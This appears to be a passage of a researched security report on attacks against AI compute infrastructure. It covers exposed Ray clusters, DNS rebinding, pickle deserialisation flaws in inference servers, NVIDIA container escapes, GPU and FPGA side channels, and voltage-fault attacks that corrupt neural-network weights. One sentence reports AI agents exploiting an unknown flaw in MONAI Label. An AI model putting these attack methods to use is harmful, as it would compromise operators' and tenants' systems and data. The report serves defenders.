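Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers could have used the same access to steal source code, models and datasets. One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of such files, but they show no evidence that anyone copied it. An intruder could also alter a model wherever the cluster has permission to write, though Oligo reports no case of this. Ray's default Amazon role has broad storage access, which would extend the risk to a company's other buckets.

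The lack of known cases of weight theft is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Cryptocurrency miners leave obvious traces, such as high processor use and payments to a known account, but someone who wanted the weights could copy them once and leave.

Oligo's most quoted figure is the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet, which it gives as more than 230,000 in one passage and more than 200,000 in another. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and that some are honeypots, decoys that imitate a weak server to attract attackers. They give no number for either group. Some reports have wrongly called all the exposed servers compromised.

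Counts from the first campaign are just as hard to compare. Oligo reported thousands of exposed servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide in March 2024. Censys and Shodan, the search engine Oligo used, both scan the internet for reachable machines, and their counts depend on what each accepts as a Ray server. The apparent growth in exposed servers since then is a poor guide to how many companies have left real clusters open.

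### Reaching a private cluster through a browser

Keeping Ray off the internet did not fully protect it either. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the security advisory for CVE-2025-62593, describes how a malicious website or advertisement could attack a developer running Ray on a laptop.

An attacker who can't reach Ray directly can reach it through the developer's browser. Ray checked the User-Agent header, in which a browser identifies itself, to block requests from browsers, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that header. Browsers also stop one website from controlling another, which the attacker gets around with DNS rebinding. After the developer's browser loads a malicious site, the attacker changes the network address behind the site's name to that of the developer's machine. The browser then treats Ray as part of the same site and passes on the attacker's job. The same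 method can reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network.

This attack weakens Anyscale's original argument more than the ShadowRay campaigns do, because it could work even against a developer who followed the documentation. The victims of those campaigns had ignored that documentation. The advisory attributes the vulnerability to the long-standing decision not to require authentication.

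Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. On 17 August 2026 CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws and gave federal agencies until 20 August to act, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC, also lists the flaw in its weekly digest of CISA's additions, *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026). CISA's description, reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability*, mentions the route through Firefox and Safari but not who was attacked or what the attackers took.

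Version 2.52.0 also added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier, but left it off by default. That default was assigned its own vulnerability number, CVE-2025-34351, and GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) records Anyscale's plan to change it. Ray 2.59 turned authentication on for single-machine clusters. According to Ray's documentation in mid-November 2026, operators of larger clusters still had to turn it on themselves, and version 2.61 will require it everywhere unless an operator opts out.

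### When reading a message runs code

Inference servers have a different recurring flaw, in how they exchange data. To send an object such as a list of settings to another machine, a program serialises it, or turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiver deserialises the bytes to rebuild the object. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can describe almost any object because its bytes may include instructions to call functions during rebuilding. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose a function that runs before the receiver can inspect the rebuilt object. Model files saved with pickle carry the same danger, which Unit 42 exploited when it swapped a customer's model on Vertex AI.

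Oligo documented a family of such flaws in November 2025 and named it ShadowMQ. The first case was in Meta's software for running its Llama models, which unpickled any message that arrived at a network port. Meta switched to JSON, a plain-text data format, in October 2024. Oligo then found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied some of the vulnerable code from one project to another, and one vulnerable file in SGLang carried a note that it came from vLLM.

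By the time Oligo published its findings, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their servers. vLLM's developers had left the flaw in an old version of its engine but made a newer engine the default. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had none. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must reach the port that the servers use to communicate with each other, which is normally separate from the port that receives users' prompts. A chatbot on the public internet is therefore not automatically vulnerable, but an intruder elsewhere in the cluster could use the flaw to take over the machines that hold the model's weights.

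Separating the ports does not help when the flaw is in the public interface. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz described such a flaw in Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. The attacker could use an ordinary Triton feature to read and write that area, and then take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed those flaws, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists further vulnerabilities in Triton versions before 26.05, so operators who last updated in 2025 need to update again.

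### Other AI tools under attack in 2026

Attackers have also targeted the tools around the cluster. MLflow, which records experiments and stores models, had a flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests to internal addresses. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported in August that attackers were using the flaw to steal cloud credentials. The metadata service is an obvious target for this method. CISA listed the MLflow flaw in the same week as the one in Ray.

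A password is not enough if the software checks too little else, as happened with LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' language models and stores the keys to those accounts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that two of its test functions ran any command for anyone with a valid LiteLLM key, including users with few permissions. Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security company, found that a second flaw, in a web framework that LiteLLM uses, removed the need for a key. In June, CISA confirmed attacks on the first flaw but published no details, so it is unclear whether the attackers also used the second.

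In November, AI agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and took full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). Patching cannot stop an attack on an unknown flaw, so restricting network access to the server matters more.

### Authentication, private networks and safer formats

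Ray's authentication uses a token, a secret that every machine and user in a cluster shares. It would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting jobs. According to Ray's documentation, however, tokens never expire, Ray stores them unencrypted by default, and anyone listening to unencrypted traffic can read them. Because everyone has the same token, administrators can't use it to give some users fewer rights than others.

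The new default also requires more setup from operators. From version 2.61, the command that starts a cluster's main machine fails without a token, so if a team hasn't distributed one, its cluster won't start after the upgrade. Someone in a hurry may turn authentication off, which takes one setting. Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

Private networking protects the cluster even when a password leaks or the software has an unknown flaw. The operator gives the machines only internal addresses, and engineers connect through an encrypted tunnel. According to Anyscale, recent releases of KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes, can restrict which machines may contact a cluster, require machines to prove their identity with certificates, and use Kubernetes permissions to decide which users get access. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform applies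 similar restrictions by default, so data scientists don't have to know about them. None of these measures stops an attack from inside the network, such as one from a malicious library in another job that is allowed to contact the cluster.

Fixing unsafe deserialisation requires changing the code. Developers can replace pickle with a format that holds only data, such as JSON for messages or safetensors for model weights. They then have to define what each message may contain, which is more work than sending a whole Python object. Pickle's convenience helps explain why the flaw spread. Where pickle has to stay, the receiver can first check for a cryptographic code that only a machine with the right key could have produced, as NVIDIA did in TensorRT-LLM. Ray can't give up pickle-like formats entirely, because it sends functions from one machine to another to run.

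## Container escapes and leaks between tenants sharing GPUs

An attacker who takes over an inference server or submits a job to an open cluster usually ends up inside a container. Neighbouring containers may hold the work of other teams if a company runs its own machine, or of competitors if a GPU cloud puts several customers on one server. How much of that work the attacker can reach depends on how well the container isolates what runs inside it and on which parts of the hardware the tenants share.

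### What a container needs before it can use a GPU

An ordinary container has its own files and no access to the host's GPU. To use the GPU, a program in the container needs the device files through which it sends work to the driver, and NVIDIA libraries that match the host's driver version. Whoever builds the container can't know which version the host will have, so software on the host has to add the device files and libraries when the container starts.

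Most systems with NVIDIA chips use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give containers access to the GPU. Wiz explains that installing the toolkit makes it the default way of starting containers in Docker, a widely used container program. The toolkit adds a step, called a hook, to the start-up sequence that places the GPU's devices, libraries and tools inside the container.

The hook runs on the host as root, because a container can't grant itself access to hardware. It also runs before the host has applied many of the restrictions that will confine the finished container. The hook therefore has full control of the server while it briefly works among files that the tenant supplied.

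### A setting inherited from the tenant

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in one of these hooks that the company's researchers reported in May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. A container image, the package from which a container starts, can include environment variables, settings that programs read as they launch. The hook inherited these variables from the image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library, so a tenant could put a malicious library in the image and have the host's hook run it as root. The build file for such an image needs only three lines.

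The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0. A tenant with root on the host can read or alter the models and data of every other tenant on that server. According to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*, CVE-2025-23266 affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, up to 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in July 2025 in toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1, though Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, which conflicts with NVIDIA's bulletin. Operators who attached GPUs through the newer Container Device Interface were already safe if they ran toolkit version 1.17.5 or later.

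Operators who couldn't update at once could disable the hook. Some jobs might then fail, because the hook helps containers built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on a host with an older driver.

Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% could be vulnerable, according to SC Media. The Hacker News reported this less carefully, as the share that the flaw "affects". The estimate is best read as a measure of how widely the faulty software was installed, since it doesn't show how many of those environments ran containers from strangers. The 37% could include a company that builds all its own images, where an attacker would first have to tamper with one of them, as well as a GPU cloud that runs customers' containers all day, which is in much more danger.

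Companies also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it "Important" instead of "Critical" because an attacker first needs some access inside a container. Ashur and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability*, say AI workloads are "most likely safe", partly for the same reason. But according to Wiz, an attacker can trick a developer into running a malicious image, or get one into a repository that the company trusts. On a service that sells container time on shared GPUs, every customer gets access to a container by signing up, so Red Hat's condition offers little protection.

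### The incomplete fix and the flaws that followed

Wiz had found an earlier escape in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. The toolkit checked the locations of certain files in the container and attached them a moment later. In between, a tenant could replace one of them with a link to the host's entire file system, and then read the host's files but not change them. However, the attacker could still send requests through Docker's control channel to start a new container with full privileges. Wiz found that several cloud providers were exposed, and that in some cases an attacker could take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants.

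NVIDIA's first fix, in September 2024, blocked some uses of such links. Yupeng (2025) reports in *CVE-2025-23359* that Lei Wang of Huawei bypassed it using storage shared between containers and another well-timed change. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the same gap. Operators who had updated promptly therefore stayed exposed for more than four months, until version 1.17.4 came out in February 2025.

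GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* records that, from that version, the toolkit by default no longer attaches CUDA compatibility libraries from the container to the default library path. An operator can restore the old behaviour, but Trend Micro warns that doing so makes the flaw exploitable again. The hook behind the July 2025 escape also served to make mismatched CUDA versions work together, so the first three flaws in this table all come from providing that compatibility.

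| Flaw | Made public | Cause | Severity | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A file could change between check and use | 9.0 | Releases before the September 2024 update | That update, incompletely; 1.17.4 in full |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | A way around the first fix | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A root process inherited the tenant's settings | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
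| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | A host program followed the tenant's links out of the container | 8.5 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Something could change between check and use | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The fourth flaw is in a different hook. Li (2025), in *CVE-2025-23267*, explains that the hook ran a host program on the container's files without confining the program, so a tenant could make it overwrite the host's files. The fifth flaw has a similar cause to the first. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows that it also affects the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround for anyone who can't update. An operator who installed every fix in 2025 was vulnerable again by the following summer. More flaws of this type are likely as long as a root process has to handle files that a tenant controls.

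### Whether a container is a security boundary

Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that a provider should put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. By contrast, *GPUnion* (2025), which describes a system for sharing GPUs across a campus, states that starting the system's containers with NVIDIA's toolkit guarantees isolation from the host and from neighbouring jobs. The toolkit's record contradicts this. The system also checks images before it runs them and keeps a list of approved base images, which should stop some malicious downloads but probably not a user who adds something hostile to an approved base.

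Operators can reduce the risk by restricting containers further. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites a study of 59 CVEs in the programs that start and run containers. The study tested exploits for 13 of them, and all 13 stemmed from parts of the host that were exposed inside the container. It also found that the kernel's limits on what a program may do were better at stopping attackers from gaining privileges than the container's own isolation. But these limits would have done little against the toolkit's flaws, because the hook runs outside them.

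Google's gVisor isolates containers more strongly by putting an extra layer of kernel-like software between them and the host, but Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could still bring the host's files into a gVisor container. The last step to full control needed changes on some systems, though.

Wiz's argument therefore holds for tenants who may be hostile to each other, but it is weaker for colleagues in one department. Their more likely problem is a careless download, and the operator knows who ran it, so a container with an up-to-date toolkit may be enough.

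A tenant with its own virtual machine has its own kernel. If the provider assigns a GPU to that machine, the driver and the toolkit also run inside it, so an attacker who escapes from a container gets root only on a machine that the same tenant already rents. Ashur and Hassan point out that managed Kubernetes services from Google and Amazon can run containers on virtual machines, which confines an escape to one virtual machine. This protects tenants from each other only if they have separate virtual machines. If a company runs three departments' containers in one virtual machine, that machine does not separate the departments from each other.

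Virtual machines have been less convenient than containers for GPU work on Kubernetes, but they are becoming easier to use. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has announced GPU support for Kata Containers, lightweight virtual machines that behave like containers. The support is also meant to help customers who want confidential computing.

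The virtual machine's boundary can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine. Each specially made network packet sent from inside a virtual machine returned about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the sender could repeat this indefinitely. Yibelo demonstrated the leak on live sandboxes run by Vercel, a web hosting company that runs each customer's code in its own small virtual machine. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host and took control of it.

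The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, has a severity score of 9.3. It is in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, so a provider could configure its virtual machines correctly and still be exposed. Vercel said no report in its security challenge showed anyone reading a customer's data, and by mid-October nobody had reported a real attack. The test did not involve GPUs, but GPU clouds whose hosts use the same kernel code for their virtual machines would also need the fix.

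A virtual machine is still a better barrier than a container, because it exposes much less of the host's software to the tenant. But it doesn't determine how tenants share the GPU, and some attacks begin in the GPU itself. For example, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes bit flips that gave researchers root access to a host.

### Ways to share an accelerator

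Providers divide accelerators among tenants because a modern GPU is expensive and many jobs need only part of one. FPGAs can also be shared and have leaks of their own. The main ways of sharing a GPU differ in how much of it each tenant has to itself.

| Arrangement | What each tenant has alone | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the GPU, and separate memory addresses | Compute units, caches, memory capacity and the driver |
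| MIG partition | A fixed set of compute units and a fixed part of the memory and cache | Some supporting hardware and, when tenants are in containers, the driver |
| Virtual GPU | A virtual machine with its own kernel and driver | The physical GPU, by turns or in partitions, and the host software that manages it |
| Whole GPU in a shared server | Everything on that GPU | The server's main memory and, when tenants are in containers, the kernel and driver |
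| Whole server | Everything in the machine during the lease | The network, storage, and firmware that the next tenant inherits |

Time-slicing is the simplest way to share a GPU. The GPU switches rapidly between programs, much as an ordinary processor does. One tenant can use up the memory and make another's job fail, and some GPU errors can stop everyone's work. Time-slicing is better suited to notebooks shared within a team than to workloads from unrelated tenants.

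Tenants who take turns on the same circuits also depend on the GPU to clear the data the last program left. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Those chips did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so a second program could read what remained. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected, and the other makers have since released fixes for at least some of their devices.

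MIG gives each tenant separate circuits, and NVIDIA advertises the separation as complete and enforced by hardware. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found exceptions. One found that partitions shared part of the hardware that translates memory addresses, and the other found that some information leaked between separate sections of the cache.

Virtual GPUs can use time-slicing or MIG underneath. Each tenant has its own driver, so an attacker who exploits a fault in that driver doesn't directly gain control of a neighbour's machine. The host still runs a manager that shares the chip among the tenants' drivers.

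### A leak between partitions of one GPU

Nazaraliyev and colleagues' attack on MIG works because NVIDIA's GH200 lets the GPU use the Arm processor's main memory as well as its own. The GPU counts how often a program running on it reads a piece of main memory, and after 256 reads (the default setting) the driver moves that piece to the GPU's faster memory. The researchers found 256 counters for this on the chip, and all partitions share them.

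A tenant can therefore learn about a neighbour's activity by watching its own memory. It reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits, and then makes the remaining reads. If the page doesn't move, the neighbour's activity has probably taken over the counter. The tenant can also time the moves, because the driver responds more slowly when it is busy with another tenant. Neither method needs administrator rights.

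The first use is a covert channel, in which a program inside the victim's partition, such as a malicious library with no network access, deliberately sends data to an accomplice. The counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5%. At the lower rate, copying a 14-gigabyte model (roughly 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each) would take about five months, while a password would take a fraction of a second. A version based on delays was nearly as fast but worked in only about half of the runs.

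The second use is a side channel, where the victim doesn't cooperate. Using 48-second recordings of the delays, the researchers identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained the classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, a setup closer to what an attacker would face. They also recognised programs that ran only on the neighbour's CPU, with up to 89% accuracy across 25 benchmarks.

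Researchers estimated the combined length of a prompt to Google's Gemma 3 1B and the model's answer to within 4.6 tokens on average. That test used 20 prompts and one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many at once. In another test, the researchers identified ten programs from the counters alone, but only after changing how the programs reserved memory so that the programs would use the counters.

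NVIDIA called the leak coarse, which is fair for these results. An attacker learns which model is running and roughly how much text it handles, but doesn't see the text or the weights. Knowing the model could still help an attacker choose prompts that exploit its weaknesses, and a company may not want a competitor to know how heavily it uses a model.

To close the leak, NVIDIA would have to give each partition its own counters and keep one tenant's work from delaying another's in the driver. Virtual GPUs would provide separate drivers if NVIDIA offered them on Arm, but the researchers suspect that the delays might reappear in the host's manager. Existing detection tools would probably miss a spy in a neighbouring partition, because they look for contention in the GPU's performance counters, which MIG does divide between partitions.

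### A leak between separate GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops leaks through the counters, but GPUs in one server still share main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one tenant can observe another through this shared memory. The attacker repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times the reads, which slow down when the other tenant's GPU writes to many different places in memory.

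The likely cause is the IOMMU, which keeps its lookup tables in main memory and reads them more often when a GPU accesses many pages. On the researchers' workstation, the signal disappeared when they switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it on. They could not repeat this check on their other two machines. Leaving the IOMMU off would be a poor remedy because it would remove the limits on what each GPU can read.

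This covert channel is slow, but at 20 bits per second it could pass a 256-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds. It sent 512 random bits at that rate without an error. An attacker could also use it as a side channel to measure how long a neighbour's language model took to answer, and estimate the length of the answer from that. The attacker's ranking of answers by length had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking when the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when they let the model end its own answers.

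Those correlations cover only the runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began. For the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine attempts. It also required gaps of about two seconds between requests, and the server's memory had to be under load. The attacker can create that load, at some cost and some risk of being noticed.

Song and colleagues also tried to detect whether the model had refused a request, which would show that a neighbour had asked for something forbidden. On the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.955, where guessing gives 0.5. On the 14-billion-parameter version, they reached 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and detection failed in a third. Detection was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B, and they found no signal on Mistral-7B because it answered forbidden questions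 at full length.

The attack worked on models set up to run partly from main memory, with which their GPUs constantly exchange data. It did no better than chance on a more typical production server, which ran vLLM with a common add-on that stores intermediate results in main memory. This held across four configurations, including a continuous batch of 48 requests. That server wrote to memory in short bursts, and other tests suggest that the signal needs sustained writes averaging more than about 2 gigabytes per second. The method probably poses little risk to most customers who keep the whole model in GPU memory.

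The leak crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts. The researchers did not test virtual machines. A virtual machine's separate kernel seems unlikely to help by itself, since two virtual machines on one server can still share memory hardware.

Putting tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to each part of main memory, helps much more. Servers with two processor sockets have separate controllers. The attacker's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. A neighbour on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds, while a neighbour on the other controller added 0.3. However, if each socket counts as one controller, a two-socket server has room for only two such groups of tenants.

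Tenants can also hide their activity by constantly accessing a fixed 256 mebibytes of main memory. Even an attacker who had retrained on the disguised signal could then only guess, though the researchers have not measured how much this would slow a real service. Renting the whole server removes the other tenants and both of these leaks, but the customer then pays for any GPUs that sit idle.

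## Customer-designed circuits on cloud FPGAs

A tenant who rents a GPU chooses the programs that run on circuits fixed by the chip's maker, while a tenant who rents an FPGA can choose the circuits too. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks, memories and multipliers joined by programmable wiring. A configuration file called the bitstream determines what each block does and how the blocks connect. A company might use an FPGA to build a circuit that only does the arithmetic of a single neural network. No other form of cloud customisation lets tenants change the hardware at such a low level, but this control also allows electrical attacks that permission settings cannot block.

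### From a design to a loaded circuit

An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Design software turns the description into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. It then assigns each component a place on the chip and routes the wires. Engineers with their own FPGA would then generate the bitstream and load it.

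Cloud providers do this last step themselves. On Amazon's F2 machines, the customer submits a "design checkpoint", a file holding the placed and routed circuit, and Amazon turns it into a loadable image. AWS says its example designs take 30 to 90 minutes to build. According to an answer about the older F1 machines on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, Amazon encrypts the bitstream and the customer never sees it. Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* describes a similar service, in which "attestation" means validating the customer's netlist, not the machine, before producing the bitstream.

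AWS divides each F2 FPGA into the Shell, which is Amazon's interface logic, and the Custom Logic, which is the customer's circuit. The circuit connects to the server only through the Shell. The Shell also limits the harm from some mistakes, for example by answering a request from the server if the circuit doesn't do so within 8 microseconds. On Azure, Microsoft rejects any design that connects to the card's network ports. These rules cover the wires a circuit may use and the signals it may send, but circuits on one chip also affect each other through the power supply.

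### How a voltage drop becomes a wrong answer

All the logic on the chip draws current through the same supply network. When one circuit suddenly draws more, the voltage falls for its neighbours too, by roughly

voltage drop ≈ I·R + L·(di/dt)

where I is the current, R the resistance of the supply network, L its inductance (its opposition to changes in current), and di/dt the speed at which the current changes. Suppose the resistance is 1 milliohm and the inductance 10 picohenries. An extra 10 amperes then costs 10 millivolts through resistance. If the current rises within a nanosecond, inductance costs another 100 millivolts during the rise. The logic runs on about one volt, so a sudden demand does much more harm than a steady one.

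Capacitors on the board supply extra current until the regulators respond. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule for sizing them, C = 2ΔI/(f·ΔV), where ΔI is the change in current that the board's maker expects, ΔV is the voltage drop the chip can tolerate, and f is the regulator's switching frequency. The maker fixes C in advance, so a circuit that changes its current by more than expected causes a larger drop than the chip can tolerate.

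Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. A clock signal triggers each storage element to record its input, and designers set the clock slow enough for even the slowest signal to arrive in time. During a voltage drop the signals arrive late, but the clock does not slow down because its circuits have a separate supply. The storage element then records whatever value is on the wire, which may be the previous result.

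In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) tested an FPGA's multipliers on 10,000 random inputs while a neighbouring circuit wasted power. Some wrong answers repeated the previous result, and others had no obvious pattern. Nearly every answer was wrong when 24,000 power-wasting cells were switched on together.

The best-known power-wasting circuit is the ring oscillator, a loop that inverts its own signal, so it flips between 0 and 1 as fast as the chip allows. One oscillator uses little power, but an attacker can fit thousands into a small region and start them at once.

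### Sensing a neighbour through the power supply

An attacker can use the same effect to monitor a neighbouring circuit. A delay sensor sends a signal along a chain of logic elements and counts how many it passes before the next clock tick. When the neighbouring circuit is more active, the voltage falls and the signal passes fewer elements. Luo and colleagues used a sensor with 128 steps and adjusted it so that the signal passed about 90 of them at normal voltage.

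Rakin and colleagues ran three layers of a neural network beside the sensor. Its readings swung much more during the two convolution layers, which do many multiplications, than during the pooling layer, which only shrinks the data. Between layers, the reading returned to about 90. An attacker could therefore tell the types of layer apart and see when each began, though these readings did not reveal the weights. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers extracted an encryption key with a power sensor, so small secrets may be at more risk than large models.

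### Two attacks on neural networks

DeepStrike uses the sensor to time its faults. The victim was LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, running on a PYNQ-Z1 development board. Without the attack, the network read 96.17% of the test digits correctly. The attacker's circuit waited for the first layer to start, counted clock cycles until the target layer, and then wasted power in 10-nanosecond bursts. Accuracy fell by up to 14% after 4,500 bursts aimed at the second convolution layer. Bursts at random moments reduced accuracy much less.

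The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and no access to its inputs or outputs, and the power-wasting circuit used about 15% of the chip's logic. But the damage was modest for so many bursts, and LeNet-5 is tiny compared with any model a company would pay to protect.

Deep-Dup does far more damage with fewer faults because it attacks the weights on their way to the chip. A large model doesn't fit in the FPGA's own memory, so the circuit fetches its weights from separate memory, one package per clock tick. If a voltage drop delays one package, the receiver can record it twice and lose the next. Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on a ZCU104 development board, whose chip has the same structure as those in Amazon's F1. They gave the power-wasting circuits 13.38% of the chip's resources.

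Most weights have little effect on accuracy, so the attacker has to find the few that matter. Deep-Dup's search algorithm injects trial faults, checks the victim model's outputs and keeps the faults that do the most harm. Thirty faults cut the score of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in pictures, from 0.428 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Twenty faults chosen to disrupt its detection of people cut its score on that task from 0.60 to 0.05. By contrast, 100 randomly placed faults left the accuracy of VGG-11, an image classifier, almost unchanged.

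The search also makes the attack harder to carry out. The attacker has to query the victim's model and see its answers, and each fault took about a hundred rounds of trials. The chip loads YOLOv2's weights again for every image, so the attacker would apparently have to repeat the faults each time. A model's owner would probably also notice a targeted attack. Rakin and colleagues made another classifier, ResNet-50, mislabel every ostrich with 26 faults, but its overall accuracy fell from 73% to 47%.

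As one defence, they tried keeping the three most sensitive layers of a small classifier on the chip, where the attack can't reach them, but this only raised the number of faults needed from 14 to 29. Sending the weights in a new random order each time worked better against an attacker who didn't know the model. Accuracy was still 53% after 180 faults, compared with 11% after 28 faults on the unprotected model. But Rakin and colleagues cite a study in which such shuffling used up to nine times as much energy and cut throughput by a factor of 3.7.

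### Who shares a chip in 2026

DeepStrike and Deep-Dup both assume that the attacker and the victim occupy separate regions of one chip at the same time. This is possible because an operator can reload one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps running. But *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) found that providers rented each FPGA to one customer at a time. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) reported the same and attributed it to security concerns. *MaliGNNoma* (Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) said that no provider yet offered simultaneous sharing commercially.

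Amazon and Microsoft still appear to give each FPGA to only one customer at a time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists sizes with one, two or eight FPGAs and no fractions of a chip, although it doesn't explicitly state that customers never share a chip. Microsoft rents machines with one to four FPGA cards, but it advises against new deployments and will retire the machines on 31 May 2027. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent have also offered FPGAs, but the evidence for them is several years old.

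One Amazon customer therefore probably can't use DeepStrike or Deep-Dup against another today. Shared power is still a risk within a single customer's design, because companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and a malicious block shares its power supply with everything else the customer loads. Alrahis and colleagues count such suppliers among the possible attackers. A customer with a whole FPGA can also overload it until it crashes. Alrahis and colleagues cite an estimate that the downtime costs the provider ten times what the attack costs the attacker.

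FPGAs also play a smaller part in cloud AI than this research might suggest. AWS promotes F2 mainly for genomics, video, networking and data analysis, and Microsoft suggests that its FPGA customers move to GPUs or other accelerators. But AWS is still expanding F2, and its *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced four more regions in November 2025.

Tenants who use a chip in turn never draw power from it at the same time, but one tenant's circuit can warm the chip and the next tenant's circuit can measure the heat. Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, in *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs*, put the speed of this channel at less than one bit per second. Both tenants have to cooperate, so this method can't take data from an unwilling tenant, and they have to keep getting the same chip one after the other. Amazon's Shell makes it harder to tell whether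 a tenant has the same chip again by hiding its serial number, but researchers have recognised individual boards by the behaviour of their memory.

### Leaks between virtual machines

Giechaskiel and colleagues' attacks worked on a real public cloud, between customers with separate FPGAs and separate virtual machines. Each F1 server held eight FPGAs, four to a processor. Each group of four shared PCIe links, which carry data between the processor and its devices. When one customer's FPGA moved a lot of data, transfers by the others in its group slowed down.

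One customer sends a 1 over this covert channel by flooding the connection and a 0 by staying idle. The other customer reads each bit by measuring its own transfer speed. The channel carried 20,000 bits per second at 99% accuracy when both machines ran Amazon's version of Linux, and 2,000 at 97% when both ran CentOS, another version of Linux. Even at the faster rate, copying a 14-gigabyte model would take about two months. To end up on the same server, each party typically launched five machines at an agreed time.

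The researchers then spied on an uncooperative victim running DeepField, a commercial product that uses neural networks to sharpen video. The attacker's transfer speed dipped slightly while the victim's FPGA was working, which showed when each conversion began and ended. A clip at 30 frames per second took about twice as long to convert as one at 15, and higher resolutions also took longer. The clips were otherwise identical, so a real attacker, who wouldn't know a clip's length, would learn less than this test suggests.

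Flooding the connection could also slow a neighbour down. Video conversion took 33% longer, download speed fell from 233 to 100 megabytes per second, and loading a large circuit took more than 30 seconds instead of about 9.

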